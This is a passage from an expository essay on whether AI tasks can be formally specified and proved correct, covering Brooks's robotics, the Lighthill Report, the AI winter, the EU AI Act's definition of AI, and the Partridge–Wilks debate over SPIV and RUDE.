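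Each step in the fetching program is reasonable, and one could probably prove that Uranus always goes through the third door its recogniser reports. But its owner wants it to go through the actual third door in the corridor. To prove that it will, an engineer needs some guarantee that the recogniser identifies doors correctly, which raises the same problem as the pedestrian detector.

### Building from perception and action

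In *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991), Rodney Brooks of MIT proposed a more radical approach, which was to build complete robots from the start and add abilities gradually. Researchers had commonly divided intelligence into parts, such as vision, reasoning and movement, expecting to combine them later. Brooks argued that nobody yet understood human-level intelligence well enough to divide it into the right parts.

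Brooks's robots ran many activities in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensing and action, with no shared central model of the world. He reported that a series of mobile robots built this way worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Like Moravec, he argued from evolution, which took billions of years to produce creatures that could move, see and survive, and very little time after that to produce expert knowledge. He therefore took moving, seeing and surviving to be the hard part.

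Evolution is weaker evidence than it looks. It may have taken a long time because the problem is hard, or only because its search was inefficient, and engineers don't have to follow the same route. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI. It proposes that researchers study complete agents in operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and require less specialised skill. The AI agents of 2026 write and test software for hours without a body, which is good evidence that robotics isn't necessary.

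A design like Brooks's also changes what a proof could be about. An engineer can read R1's rules and see what each one means for a computer cabinet. A robot without a central model may have no symbol for "door" to examine. A proof would have to cover the robot and its surroundings together, for instance by showing that the robot never comes within half a metre of a person.

### What robots could do by 2026

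In 1991 Moravec predicted that the first "universal robots" would appear between 2000 and 2010. They would climb stairs, handle most objects and do jobs such as cleaning bathrooms and cooking gourmet meals, using about a billion calculations per second. Desktop computers reached that speed around 2000, but the robots did not appear. Today a gaming graphics card exceeds even the ten trillion calculations per second that he thought would match a human brain, so the robots evidently needed more than computing power.

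Machine vision has improved greatly. Programs that learned from examples now find people, cars and cups in many camera images every second, whereas Freddy took ten minutes over one cup and saucer. Robot hands have improved much less. In September 2025 Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the current humanoid robots would not become dexterous, despite the hundreds of millions, or perhaps billions, of dollars being spent on training them. Scientific American quoted his estimate that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Six months earlier Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had called closing the gap "a few-years-away problem".

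Huang's company sells hardware for training robots, and Brooks has been criticising other people's approaches to robotics since the 1980s, so neither forecast is strong evidence. But Scientific American also reported that most humanoids were still learning in simulators or from human operators. In February 2026 Brooks was still calling the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in *Fortune*). Meanwhile, AI systems had progressed from first-year calculus to research mathematics. Moravec's contrast between reasoning and physical skill therefore still holds for handling objects, but much less for recognising them.

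Engineers made visual recognition tractable by training networks on labelled pictures, without producing a definition of a pedestrian. The result looks more like one of Marr's Type 2 solutions than a compact theory of seeing. A task can become easier to perform without becoming easier to specify. The slowness of 1970s robots was the wrong evidence for the claim that perception could never have a provable design, because better programs and faster computers have since removed the slowness while Q is still missing.

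### Disagreements about how far AI extends

Some researchers wanted a science of intelligence that excluded seeing and moving. Nilsson (1982), in *Artificial Intelligence: Engineering, Science or Slogan?*, held that AI was mainly about languages for stating knowledge as propositions and methods for manipulating those propositions. He argued for leaving out low-level vision and muscle control because the technology behind them seemed quite different from that behind reasoning and problem solving. His definition still covered much more than expert systems. For instance, it made everyday common sense a central subject because no other discipline had claimed it.

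Nilsson defended a similar position as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Pentland and Fischler, two researchers at SRI International, objected in *A More Rational View of Logic* (1983) that AI's core topics were already reasoning, perception, language and learning. They compared Nilsson's position to saying that you aren't doing physics unless you use partial differential equations. They also complained that AI programs often contained a test for whether something is a door, but programmers rarely asked what happens when a machine carries out the test. Without knowing that, Pentland and Fischler said, we don't really know what "door" means in the program.

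Their other argument concerned two backpackers who want to divide a load fairly by body weight but avoid very unequal packs, which are cumbersome. The fair ratio is the solution of a sixth-degree equation, and no exact formula gives that solution. Pentland and Fischler said that a theorem-proving program working from the axioms of algebra would get no answer, but a program that guesses and keeps improving its guess would soon get a useful one.

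That argument is about how a program should reason, not what people can prove about it. An engineer may well be able to prove that the guessing program always ends up within 1% of a true solution, even though it never uses logic. A program that reasons by flawless logic can start from a false premise, such as "this is the third door", and end up on the stairs. Nilsson's boundary groups together systems that use logic, which need not be the ones with good specifications.

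In *The Nature of AI*, Alan Bundy (1983) of the University of Edinburgh divided the field into three kinds of work: building products, modelling the mind, and studying computational techniques that might produce intelligent behaviour. He called the third mainstream AI because most researchers spent most of their time on it. He compared it with applied mathematics, which studies equations useful for modelling physical things. He argued that neither is an empirical science, because both study abstract objects such as numbers or networks. Mueller's work on elk would have belonged under modelling the mind.

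In *What kind of field is AI?*, Bundy (1990) pointed out that a theory of the mind can be true or false, but a technique can't be, any more than internal combustion can. We can still ask whether a technique has a certain property, and he counted a proof that it meets a specification as an advance in the field. His example was resolution, a method of logical inference. Logicians have proved that resolution derives only what follows from its premises, and that it can always find a contradiction if the premises contain one.

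Bundy also described how a researcher might get from a working program to a technique with a proof. Suppose a researcher uses trial and error to develop a program that invents Chinese recipes that seem good. The researcher then examines the program and finds that it matches the available ingredients against a list of known recipes. The researcher can then restate the matching method in general terms, write a specification for it and verify it. He regretted that few people bothered with these later steps. Even if they did, the proof would cover only the matching, not whether people would enjoy the food.

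In three comp.ai posts from 1990, people who accepted a wide definition of the field still disagreed about what was central to it. Jim Wood, who was at Siemens and had worked in AI for seven years, defined it as the attempt to model human reasoning methods by computer. He included robotics and neural networks because he thought each involves human reasoning. Brian Yamauchi, a researcher at the University of Rochester, preferred to define intelligence as the ability to produce complex, goal-directed behaviour "in a rich, dynamic environment", and admitted that as a roboticist he was biased. David Powers, at the University of Kaiserslautern, used a definition based on learning to guide his own work. He regarded expert systems as a spin-off from AI and by no means mainstream.

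Each view of what is central to AI makes a different part of a specification difficult. If Wood wants a program that reasons as people do, he has to find out how people reason before he can write Q. For Yamauchi's robot, P must list the surroundings the robot has to cope with, which is hard in a rich environment. Powers wanted systems that change their own behaviour as they learn, so a proof about the program may no longer apply after it learns something new. An engineer would have to prove that learning can never take the system outside its specification, or verify the system again after every change.

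## How funders, disciplines and lawmakers have drawn the boundary of AI

Wood, Yamauchi and Powers each put their own kind of research at the centre of AI. A 1982 account by James Fleck, who studied the history and sociology of the field, helps to explain why. AI researchers aim to produce intelligence but have no agreed account of what it is, so each group tends to use its own, often without stating it. The groups also depend on a scientific establishment, the people who control grants, posts and reputations. If these people accept one group's idea of AI, that group gains money, students and a say in whose work counts.

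In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which summarises how people use a term, from a working definition, which sets the goal of a research project. Funders and lawmakers also use definitions to decide who gets a grant or who must obey a rule. A definition that works well for those decisions can still be a poor guide to which problems are tractable.

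### Lighthill's three categories

In the early 1970s more and more British researchers were asking the Science Research Council for money to study AI. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's opinion and asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) published his survey together with several replies, in a volume usually known as the *Lighthill Report*. He divided the field into three categories:

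- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people for a particular purpose, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures.
- **B, building robots:** devices that mimic human abilities without doing a useful job. These included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. Lighthill also called this category the bridge between the other two.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** models of, say, part of the visual cortex, which researchers can compare with experiments.

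Lighthill thought automation (A) and models of the brain (C) had clear aims, but that automation was closer to control engineering, and brain modelling closer to neurobiology, than either was to the other. AI was therefore a single field only if B, the work meant to connect them, held it together, and he concluded that B was failing. He expected the field to split over the next 25 years.

He blamed much of the disappointment on researchers' failure to recognise the *combinatorial explosion*, the very rapid growth in the number of ways to combine items as the number of items rises. The travelling salesman's possible routes multiply this way as cities are added. Faster computers barely help, because n facts have 2ⁿ subsets, and a program that had to examine them all could handle only one more fact on a computer twice as fast.

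Lighthill argued that programs succeeded only when their programmers put in a great deal of human knowledge about a particular subject, and DENDRAL was his best example. He called this need for knowledge a serious setback to the more extreme versions of AI, whereas Feigenbaum made it his central principle. Chess programs scored positions with a formula designed by people, and Lighthill concluded that "the intelligence contribution is human".

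The combinatorial explosion is a real obstacle, but it has little to do with Lighthill's three categories. He found it in theorem proving and speech recognition, which he had put in category A, as well as in the block-stacking programs of category B. A search is tractable if it is small or if somebody finds a shortcut, whether the programmer hopes to automate a factory or to understand intelligence.

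In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy replied that the categories had no place for the study of how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application and whether the solver is an animal or a machine. He thought this study should be the field's main scientific activity. He argued that chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland made a similar point in his comments on the survey, where he let B stand for "basic" research.

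McCarthy also said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that they usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He admitted that some of them had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He thought Lighthill had misdiagnosed the problem with chess programs. Experiments had shown that the programs usually erred because they never examined the right line of play, and less often because they scored a final position badly, so a better scoring formula would have done little about their main weakness.

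McCarthy thought many AI papers announced that a computer had done something new without coherently explaining how. He called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. He had also bet the chess master David Levy £250 that a program would beat Levy by 1978, and he lost.

*Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990) describes the survey's effect on British AI. Donald Michie, who had run one of the Edinburgh departments behind the robot Freddy, recalled that the Council's own computing committee had recommended more support for machine intelligence just before Lighthill's report superseded its advice. Lighthill had asked to see Freddy when he visited Edinburgh, but did not want anyone to operate the robot or explain it to him. The project ended in February 1973, and many trained researchers left the country.

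Michie had lost his own project, so he was not neutral. But Lighthill confirms in his introduction that he was new to the field and that the chairman commissioned the survey. Lighthill also said in a 1986 interview that he had wanted to reduce enthusiasm for joint work between biologists and computer scientists.

### Britain funds AI under another name

British AI got substantial government money again in the 1980s through the Alvey Programme, which supported research in computing. Michie wrote that Alvey's officials and their academic advisers were still so sensitive to Lighthill's verdict that they avoided the term "artificial intelligence". They funded "intelligent knowledge-based systems", or IKBS, instead. The new name doesn't seem to have made the subject clearer to customers. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), which advised companies on computing, reported that no other topic in computing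 was confusing managers more.

The name affected which research was easy to justify. Planning and search were related to respected work in operations research, and logic programming could be justified on its own. Machine learning was harder to fit in, and Michie thought leaving it out was an expensive mistake. He argued that experts can't describe most of their highly developed skills, so companies were wrong to build their rules from interviews. The AI companies he knew to be making money had programs that worked out rules from examples of experts' decisions. In 1989 the firm Brainware installed one such system, with more than 30,000 rules, for Siemens.

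Michie had promoted this method for years and chose the examples, but his complaint still shows how a funding label can become a belief about the field. If officials pay for knowledge bases and call the result the whole of intelligent computing, people will judge what machines can do by how well interviews with experts work.

The programme achieved a good deal despite its name. The consultant Erik Arnold evaluated the IKBS work and, according to a summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, judged it a big success in reviving AI in the UK.

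### The fear that expert systems would stand for the whole field

AI had become fashionable in America, and some researchers feared what would follow. A panel at the 1984 convention in Austin discussed whether funding might suddenly disappear, and McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened it by describing a worst case, which he said some people were calling the "AI Winter". Within five years, the military's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would come to nothing, and every start-up would close. Researchers would then hurriedly rename their projects. He thought this was unlikely but worth guarding against.

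Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried that the field would forget its scientific questions. He told the audience about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed that such systems contained everything a person knew. When Schank said that nobody could do that yet, the developer answered that this was what expert systems were. Schank feared that newcomers would think a PhD meant building another expert system.

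B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University said the meaning of AI had shrunk to expert systems, then to rules, and then to Lisp, the programming language in which many AI programs were written. As a result, people thought they were doing AI whenever they wrote in Lisp. He estimated that useful commercial systems were about 10% AI and 90% other things, and he thought research might be better off if such systems became a separate business.

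In *Where's the AI*, Schank later traced the "inference engine view" of AI to a few projects on the West Coast, including MYCIN and DENDRAL. These were good programs but poor evidence about the rest of the field. A disappointing rule-based adviser is very weak evidence of whether a computer could learn to recognise a face. If customers thought expert systems were all of AI, they would see the failure of an expert system as a failure of AI.

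Not everyone on the panel expected a collapse. John McDermott, who had built R1, argued that disappointed customers would become better informed and keep paying for things that helped them. An audience member asked which expert systems other than R1 had succeeded. McDermott named several, but he could not say how much people used the ones outside DEC or how much money those systems saved. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the US military's research agency, expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many Lisp programs collapsed, and "AI winter" became the usual name for the years that followed.

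### The AI effect

One man in the audience, from a large company with an AI group of four, said they were already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI". They were doing this to keep expectations down, but people also often stop calling a problem AI once computers can solve it reliably, which is known as the *AI effect*. Schank had noticed something like it in his own company, where the more they learned about making products, the less the products looked like AI. David Parnas remarked in 1985 that a definition based on problems that once needed human intelligence has a sliding meaning.

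The AI effect distorts judgements about what is tractable. Suppose researchers solve 40 of 100 AI problems. If people still call all 100 AI, the field has solved 40%. If they move the 40 solved problems into other subjects, they see 60 AI problems and no solutions, and they would still see no solutions if researchers had solved 90.

It can also distort judgements about proof, as an exchange between Lighthill and McCarthy shows. Lighthill compared AI unfavourably with a British system for landing aircraft automatically. Its designers had used classical control engineering, it landed better than human pilots, and the regulator had demanded convincing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy answered that this system used radio signals that gave the aircraft's exact position and landed on a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He said a system would need AI to land without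 radio aids on a dirt strip, where it would have to tell the strip from roads by sight and might encounter cows or potholes.

The engineers of the landing system had a narrow input condition P because airports and radio beacons had removed most of the difficult cases. For the dirt strip, somebody would have to describe every kind of surface, animal and weather the aircraft might meet. Tasks with a narrow P are easier to solve by ordinary methods, and people then think of them as control engineering. The tasks they still call AI are therefore often the ones without a clear specification. Someone who concludes that little can be proved about these tasks may be right, but that conclusion was likely once people had stopped calling many of the well-specified tasks AI.

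Wang observes that many researchers add or drop the label "AI" depending on its current public image. When that image is good, sellers have a reason to call ordinary software AI, which can make AI appear to have solved problems that other methods solved long ago.

One way to avoid both distortions is to use a list written in advance, such as the one in Lighthill's 1972 survey. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, and he was discouraged by the results in ordinary speech, translation and chess. Computers now do all of these well, so hard AI problems can become tractable. But the programs for handwriting, speech and translation, like the pedestrian detector, learned from examples without anyone writing a complete Q.

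### The legal boundary in the European Union

A sliding definition is awkward for lawmakers because companies have to know whether a law applies to their software. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, counted software as an AI system if its developers had used a technique from a set list and it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that people had set. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (including expert systems), and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Critics objected that it would cover a lot of ordinary software.

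The Act the EU adopted in 2024 has no such list. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". An introductory passage says the definition should not cover systems that only carry out operations automatically under rules written by people. It also says a system can infer by learning from data or by reasoning from encoded knowledge.

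The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI under the Act because these systems draw conclusions about a new patient from knowledge that specialists have encoded. This reasoning covers MYCIN, even though people wrote all of its rules. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as sorting a database, and programs based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions with a heuristic formula.

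Lighthill and McCarthy were arguing about this kind of program. McCarthy quoted a Soviet colleague who had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. EU officials now class the standard chess program of that period as ordinary software.

The guidelines are not binding, and the distinction they make is hard to defend technically, because MYCIN and the chess program both apply human knowledge to a new situation and search through possibilities to reach an answer. The table compares the two legal definitions with what a proof could establish about some programs from earlier sections.

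| Program | 2021 draft | Adopted Act, as the 2025 guidelines read it | What a proof could establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a list | Not AI | Not AI | That the output is always correct |
| Chess program with a scoring formula | AI | Not AI | In principle that it never loses, but the direct check is far too large |
| Medical expert system such as MYCIN | AI | AI | That it follows its rules, but not that its advice is right |
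| Pedestrian detector that learned from examples | AI | AI | Very little about pedestrians, because nobody can write Q |

Neither legal column matches the last column. The chess program's legal classification changed between 2021 and 2025, although proving things about it became no easier or harder. A small expert system that asks ten yes-or-no questions would count as AI under both definitions, yet an engineer could quickly check its answers for all 1,024 combinations of responses, provided somebody had decided which answers were acceptable.

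The EU took most of its wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that revised its definition in November 2023. The OECD's definition also depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs. It lacks the EU's passage about rules written by people, but borderline cases matter less because it does not itself impose legal duties on companies.

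### What evidence the law requires

Article 15 of the Act applies only to high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. Counting as AI therefore does not by itself oblige a developer to show that a system is accurate. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and be suitably protected against attacks such as tampering with its training data.

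Article 15 does not require a proof of any of this, and other parts of the Act show that its drafters had test results in mind. Article 9 requires developers to test a high-risk system before they sell it, using "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and the technical documentation must include signed and dated test reports. A modern MYCIN would probably be high-risk because it would be medical software that needs an outside assessment. Its makers could report that specialists found 65% of its prescriptions acceptable, but Article 15 sets no minimum to compare that figure with.

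Under the Act as adopted, these duties would begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The proposal did not change the definition in Article 3(1).

Whether testing alone is enough depends on how low the failure rate must be. If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below one in 100, a developer needs about 300 tests without a failure. For the one in ten million that the aviation regulator demanded, the same calculation gives about 30 million landings. Nobody can carry out that many, so for failure rates this low a developer also needs an argument from how the system works. At any failure rate,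 the test cases must resemble those the system will meet in use, so the developer still has to say what P is.

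## Can an AI task be fully specified before the program is written?

In the 1970s some leading computer scientists wanted programmers to state P and Q at the start of a project and to develop the program and its correctness proof together. In 1986 two AI researchers, Derek Partridge and Yorick Wilks, answered that this could not work for parts of AI such as understanding English, because nobody can completely specify the task. They also doubted that proofs about programs deserve much trust, a separate objection that would also apply to a sorting program.

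### The case for specifying first

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made the best-known case for proof at a time when large software projects often ran late and contained many errors. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) said that testing can show that bugs are present but "is hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". He wanted programmers to first ask what a convincing proof would look like and then write a program to fit it, because proving a finished program correct would only add to their work. He thought this approach could produce almost bug-free systems before 1980, with a few per cent of the usual labour.

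In *Formal Techniques and Sizeable Programs*, Dijkstra could point to practical proof methods for many small programs. But his 1976 book *A Discipline of Programming* includes a "sad remark" about the spread of "baroque, ill-defined" software systems. Programmers who relied on such systems could never be sure what would happen to their programs, he wrote, so the idea of a correct program lost its meaning. Connolly (2002) posted the remark to a mailing list.

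*The Science of Programming* (Gries, 1981), a textbook that draws heavily on Dijkstra's work, introduces the method with a story about division. A programmer has to divide a whole number x by a whole number y on a machine with no division instruction. The program sets the remainder r to x and the quotient q to 0, then repeatedly subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q.

At first the programmer checks only that x = y·q + r at the end. When the program divides 6 by 3, it stops too early with q = 1 and r = 3. This passes the check, since 6 = 3·1 + 3, and the programmer needs a day to find the mistake. Later another part of the software supplies x = −2, and tracking that down costs two more days. A full specification would have caught both errors immediately:

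> P: 0 ≤ x and 0 < y
>
> Q: x = y·q + r and 0 ≤ r < y

The specification also suggests how to prove the program correct. The equation in Q holds at the start, because x = y·0 + x. Each subtraction keeps it true, because y·(q + 1) + (r − y) = y·q + r. If the program subtracts only while r ≥ y, then r never falls below zero, and when the program stops, r < y. The program must stop, because each subtraction lowers r by y, which is at least 1.

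Gries concluded that the programmer should have written P and Q first, since together they are just the definition of quotient and remainder. He took what he called a middle view, that proof should mix formality with common sense. He accepted that people had so far used the method only on programs of a page or two, but he expected it to spread to large ones within ten years.

Even so, the programmer in his story knew what division is but found Q only by running faulty programs. Tony Hoare, who had worked out many of the rules for such proofs, had also learned about specifications from a failure. *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980) describes a project he managed at the British computer maker Elliott Brothers, which the company abandoned after more than 30 person-years of work. At a meeting in October 1965, he and his senior programmers concluded that the same person should design a program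 and its specification in parallel, letting each influence the other. They also decided that an unclear specification was one of the surest signs of a faulty program.

### SPIV and RUDE

Partridge and Wilks, in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, called the ideal behind this work SPIV, for Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify. They knew that few working engineers proved anything, but thought most still assumed a weaker version, *complete specification and testability*. This version, which sorting meets, requires that the specification cover the whole task and that someone can decide whether the result of any particular run is correct.

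They overstated how rigid their opponents were. They quoted Hoare on unclear specifications but left out his preceding sentence, about designing the program and the specification in parallel. They also quoted Dijkstra as recommending that programmers consider only "intellectually manageable problems", when he had written "programs". He believed that many manageable programs exist for any problem an algorithm can solve, so his advice was more about how to write programs than which tasks to attempt.

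These corrections don't settle the dispute, because Hoare's approach still assumes that somebody will eventually have a complete Q, even if Q develops alongside the program. Partridge and Wilks argued that this was impossible for some tasks.

For those tasks Partridge and Wilks recommended RUDE (Run-Understand-Debug-Edit). The programmer starts with a rough program, runs it, works out why it behaves as it does, and changes it. They considered this the traditional method of AI, and admitted that it amounted to hacking. To make it respectable, researchers would need ways to infer a program's structure from its behaviour, to add to a program without making it steadily messier, and to judge when its performance was good enough. They said that a version of RUDE that produced reliable software was "not close at hand", but thought it was worth looking for because the alternative was no AI software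 at all.

They also ranked six opinions about which programs are acceptable, from the strictest to the most relaxed:

1. Only programs with proper proofs are acceptable.
2. Only programs that meet the standards of software engineering are acceptable.
3. Only programs based on adequate logical or linguistic theories are acceptable.
4. Expert systems are acceptable as a form of software engineering.
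5. AI programs in practical or commercial use are acceptable.
6. Working demonstration programs of the kind in AI conference papers are acceptable.

They joked that people who hold one of these opinions look down on everything lower in the list. They identified opinion 1 with SPIV, opinions 2 to 4 with complete specification and testability, and opinions 5 and 6 with RUDE.

Partridge and Wilks placed expert systems above the rest of AI, even though the rules in expert systems are heuristics without guarantees, because they had the simpler systems in mind. They thought that the developers of these, like conventional programmers, chose tasks whose correct behaviour they could specify completely in advance. This describes R1 much better than MYCIN, whose evaluators could not agree on the right prescription.

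Partridge and Wilks found that a 1983 textbook on building expert systems was closer to RUDE, because its last stage, testing, meant judging whether the output was adequate. Practitioners were still divided in the 1990s. The consultants Touche Ross advised managers who wanted knowledge-based systems to follow the disciplines of software engineering, while Fox, in *methodologies for knowledge engineering*, insisted that the technology was different. Some expert systems have a clear Q and others don't, so a manager can't decide which advice to take just from knowing that a program is an expert system.

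### Why they thought English could not be specified

According to Partridge and Wilks, SPIV works only for tasks where the set of correct behaviours is *decidable* and the program is open to proof. A set is decidable if some procedure always finishes and correctly determines whether an item belongs to it. The set of even numbers is decidable, for example, because the last digit shows whether a number is even.

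Partridge and Wilks said that natural language clearly fails the first requirement. However we describe the set of meaningful sentences, people can produce meaningful sentences outside it, and they do so every day. An example from Wilks's other work is a sentence about a car drinking petrol, which any driver understands but a rule that only animals drink would reject. They expected successful programs to match complicated patterns and to relax their rules when there was a good reason. They thought that linguists such as Noam Chomsky and Gerald Gazdar, who wanted a grammar to define exactly which sentences belong to English, were leading AI in the wrong direction.

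This is a good argument against relying on a fixed set of rules, but it does not show that English is undecidable in the mathematical sense. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of 20 words. That number is finite, and every finite set is decidable because a table could, in principle, record yes or no for each sequence. But nobody knows what to put in the table. People would disagree about many entries, and the answers would change as the language changed.

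Even undecidability would not rule out proof. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. We can still prove that Gries's division program stops, because r keeps getting smaller. Similarly, no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same way. But in the 2000s Xavier Leroy and colleagues built CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into instructions for a processor, and proved that its translations preserve the original programs' behaviour. They had to prove this only for the translations their compiler makes, which is much easier than comparing two arbitrary programs.

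### A parts list and a customer's letter

A simplified version of R1's job shows what a specification for an AI task can look like. Suppose a catalogue lists the power each part uses and says that one controller can run up to four disk drives. The input condition P requires an order made up only of parts from the catalogue. The output condition Q requires a configuration with these properties:

- Every part the customer ordered is in the configuration, and no two parts share a slot.
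- In each cabinet, the parts use no more power than the supply provides.
- The number of drives is at most four times the number of controllers.
- If the program has added a part, removing it would violate one of the other conditions.

If a customer orders six drives and one controller, the program has to add a second controller, since each controller can handle at most four drives. It can't add a third, because the configuration would work without it. Anyone can check a finished configuration against these conditions, whether the program found it by heuristics, exhaustive search or chance.

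The full specification for DEC's real catalogue would be far longer, and the company didn't have one when John McDermott started. He learned many of the requirements from experts' objections to R1's output. He was therefore using something very like RUDE on a task for which people could have written Q. If a program's developers can't write its specification at the start, that is only weak evidence that nobody ever could.

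Suppose the customer writes in a letter, "Same as last time, but with room for two more drives." The customer may want two extra drives, or only space to add them later. To prove that a program understood the sentence, we have to write a Q for understanding.

We could require the program to produce the configuration the customer meant. That is what we want, but we can't tell from the letter which configuration that is, and the customer may not have decided. We could instead require the configuration an experienced sales clerk would choose, but clerks may disagree. Or we could require the program to show the customer a parts list and place the order only if the customer approves it. A programmer could state this condition exactly and prove that the program satisfies it, but the condition would also hold if the customer approved the list without reading it.

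The company could also narrow P so that the program accepts only 50 fixed phrases, each with a meaning the company has written down. This program would have a complete specification and could be proved to meet it. It might be useful as an order form, but it would reject the letter and would not understand English.

The approval condition is still worth proving, because it would prevent the program from ordering anything without permission. For a program that translates medical instructions, one could try to prove that every number in the original also appears in the translation. This would stop the program from turning 5 milligrams into 50. It doesn't fully specify good translation, though. A program that returned the original text untranslated would satisfy it, while a good translation that changed "6 pm" to "18:00" would not. Partridge and Wilks considered only complete specifications,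 so their argument doesn't apply to proofs of limited properties like these.

### Whether "adequate" is a usable standard

Partridge and Wilks proposed *adequacy* in place of correctness. They argued that a sentence often has several more or less adequate meanings in a given context, and that insisting on exactly one right meaning is a mistake. That seems true of the customer's letter. But their suggestion for judging adequacy was little more than that a program should have no major inadequacies. Developers can approve almost anything if they decide what counts as "major" after seeing the results.

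The standard becomes usable if people choose the test cases, the judges and the pass mark beforehand. DEC's 75% target for R1 was such a pass mark, and McDermott could have missed it. Meeting such a standard is evidence of how often a program succeeds, but it doesn't prove that the program will succeed in every case.

*Is AI special in regard to its methodology?* (Partridge, 1990) summarised three other views. The computer scientist Roger Needham compared AI with chemical engineering, found no real difference, and advised AI researchers to stop worrying about foundations and get on with their work. Karen Sparck Jones, who worked on language and information retrieval, also thought AI programming was best treated as a kind of engineering, but distinguished the adequacy of AI programs from correctness as software engineers normally understand it. John McCarthy complained that AI had no agreed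 standards for evaluating its research.

Needham's comparison with a chemical plant helps Partridge and Wilks more than it hurts them. A plant's owners specify how much product it must make and how pure the product must be, but nobody expects the plant to be correct in the way a sorting program is. If AI is ordinary engineering, its programs can also be judged by whether they are adequate, provided that somebody sets numerical requirements.

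Later developments support Partridge and Wilks's main practical point. Today's language models translate, summarise and answer questions in ordinary English, although nobody has written a complete specification of English. Their developers rely on tests and human ratings. This method differs somewhat from RUDE because developers get most of a model's behaviour by training it on text, and they usually can't trace an error to a particular rule and edit it, the way McDermott could with R1.

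### Attempts to combine the two methods

Some people thought AI programmers could combine trial and error with formal specifications. Jack Mostow suggested in a 1985 reply to Partridge that developers revise the specification instead of the program. Software would then turn each new specification into a working program more or less automatically. Partridge and Wilks objected that this still requires a formal specification at every stage.

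Mostow's proposal seems sensible for the parts list, because when DEC introduces a new kind of drive, someone adds a condition and generates the program again. We could also generate a program from any of the candidate conditions for the customer's letter, but we would still have no definition of understanding.

Alan Bundy proposed identifying the technique inside a working program and then specifying and verifying it, so the formal work comes after the program is written. For example, a language program might contain a method for matching a phrase to a customer's earlier orders. A researcher could specify and verify that method without claiming that the whole program understands letters. Ford (1987) went further in *Artificial intelligence and software engineering*, arguing that many new kinds of software would require merging the two disciplines.

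Steve Easterbrook of the University of Sussex criticized the contrast itself when he reviewed a later book by Partridge in *Book reviews* (Easterbrook and Krause, 1992). He said Partridge had confused science with engineering. A doctoral student may write a program only to find out whether an idea works, and such a program doesn't need to be robust because nobody will depend on it. He also thought Partridge had caricatured software engineers, who did not claim that computers were suitable only for problems with formal specifications.

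Easterbrook cited Meir Lehman's 1980 classification of programs. For some programs, the specification alone determines whether they are correct. Others solve a stated problem, and people judge them against that statement. A third group are part of a real-world activity, and people judge them by whether they are acceptable and valuable. Easterbrook said that large systems nearly always belong to this third group, where correctness doesn't apply.

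This seems to be the best reply to Partridge and Wilks, who partly anticipated it. At the end of their report, they mentioned a suggestion that SPIV might be wrong for much conventional software too. David Parnas's 1985 complaint that missile-defence software lacked a trustworthy specification was also not specific to AI. The developers of a hospital appointment system with no AI still have to find out what the staff need, and the staff may change their minds after using it. People can also write specifications for some AI tasks, including R1's. Partridge and Wilks were right that some tasks lack a complete Q, but wrong to treat this as a boundary between AI and software engineering.

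### Doubts about proof itself

Partridge and Wilks based their second doubt, about whether programs are open to proof, on *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). In it, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used the result elsewhere. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. More recently, American and Japanese mathematicians published contradictory results about the same object, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof.

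De Millo and colleagues said that program proofs would never get this kind of scrutiny because they are so long and tedious that nobody wants to read them or discuss them with colleagues. People would therefore have to accept them on faith or not at all.

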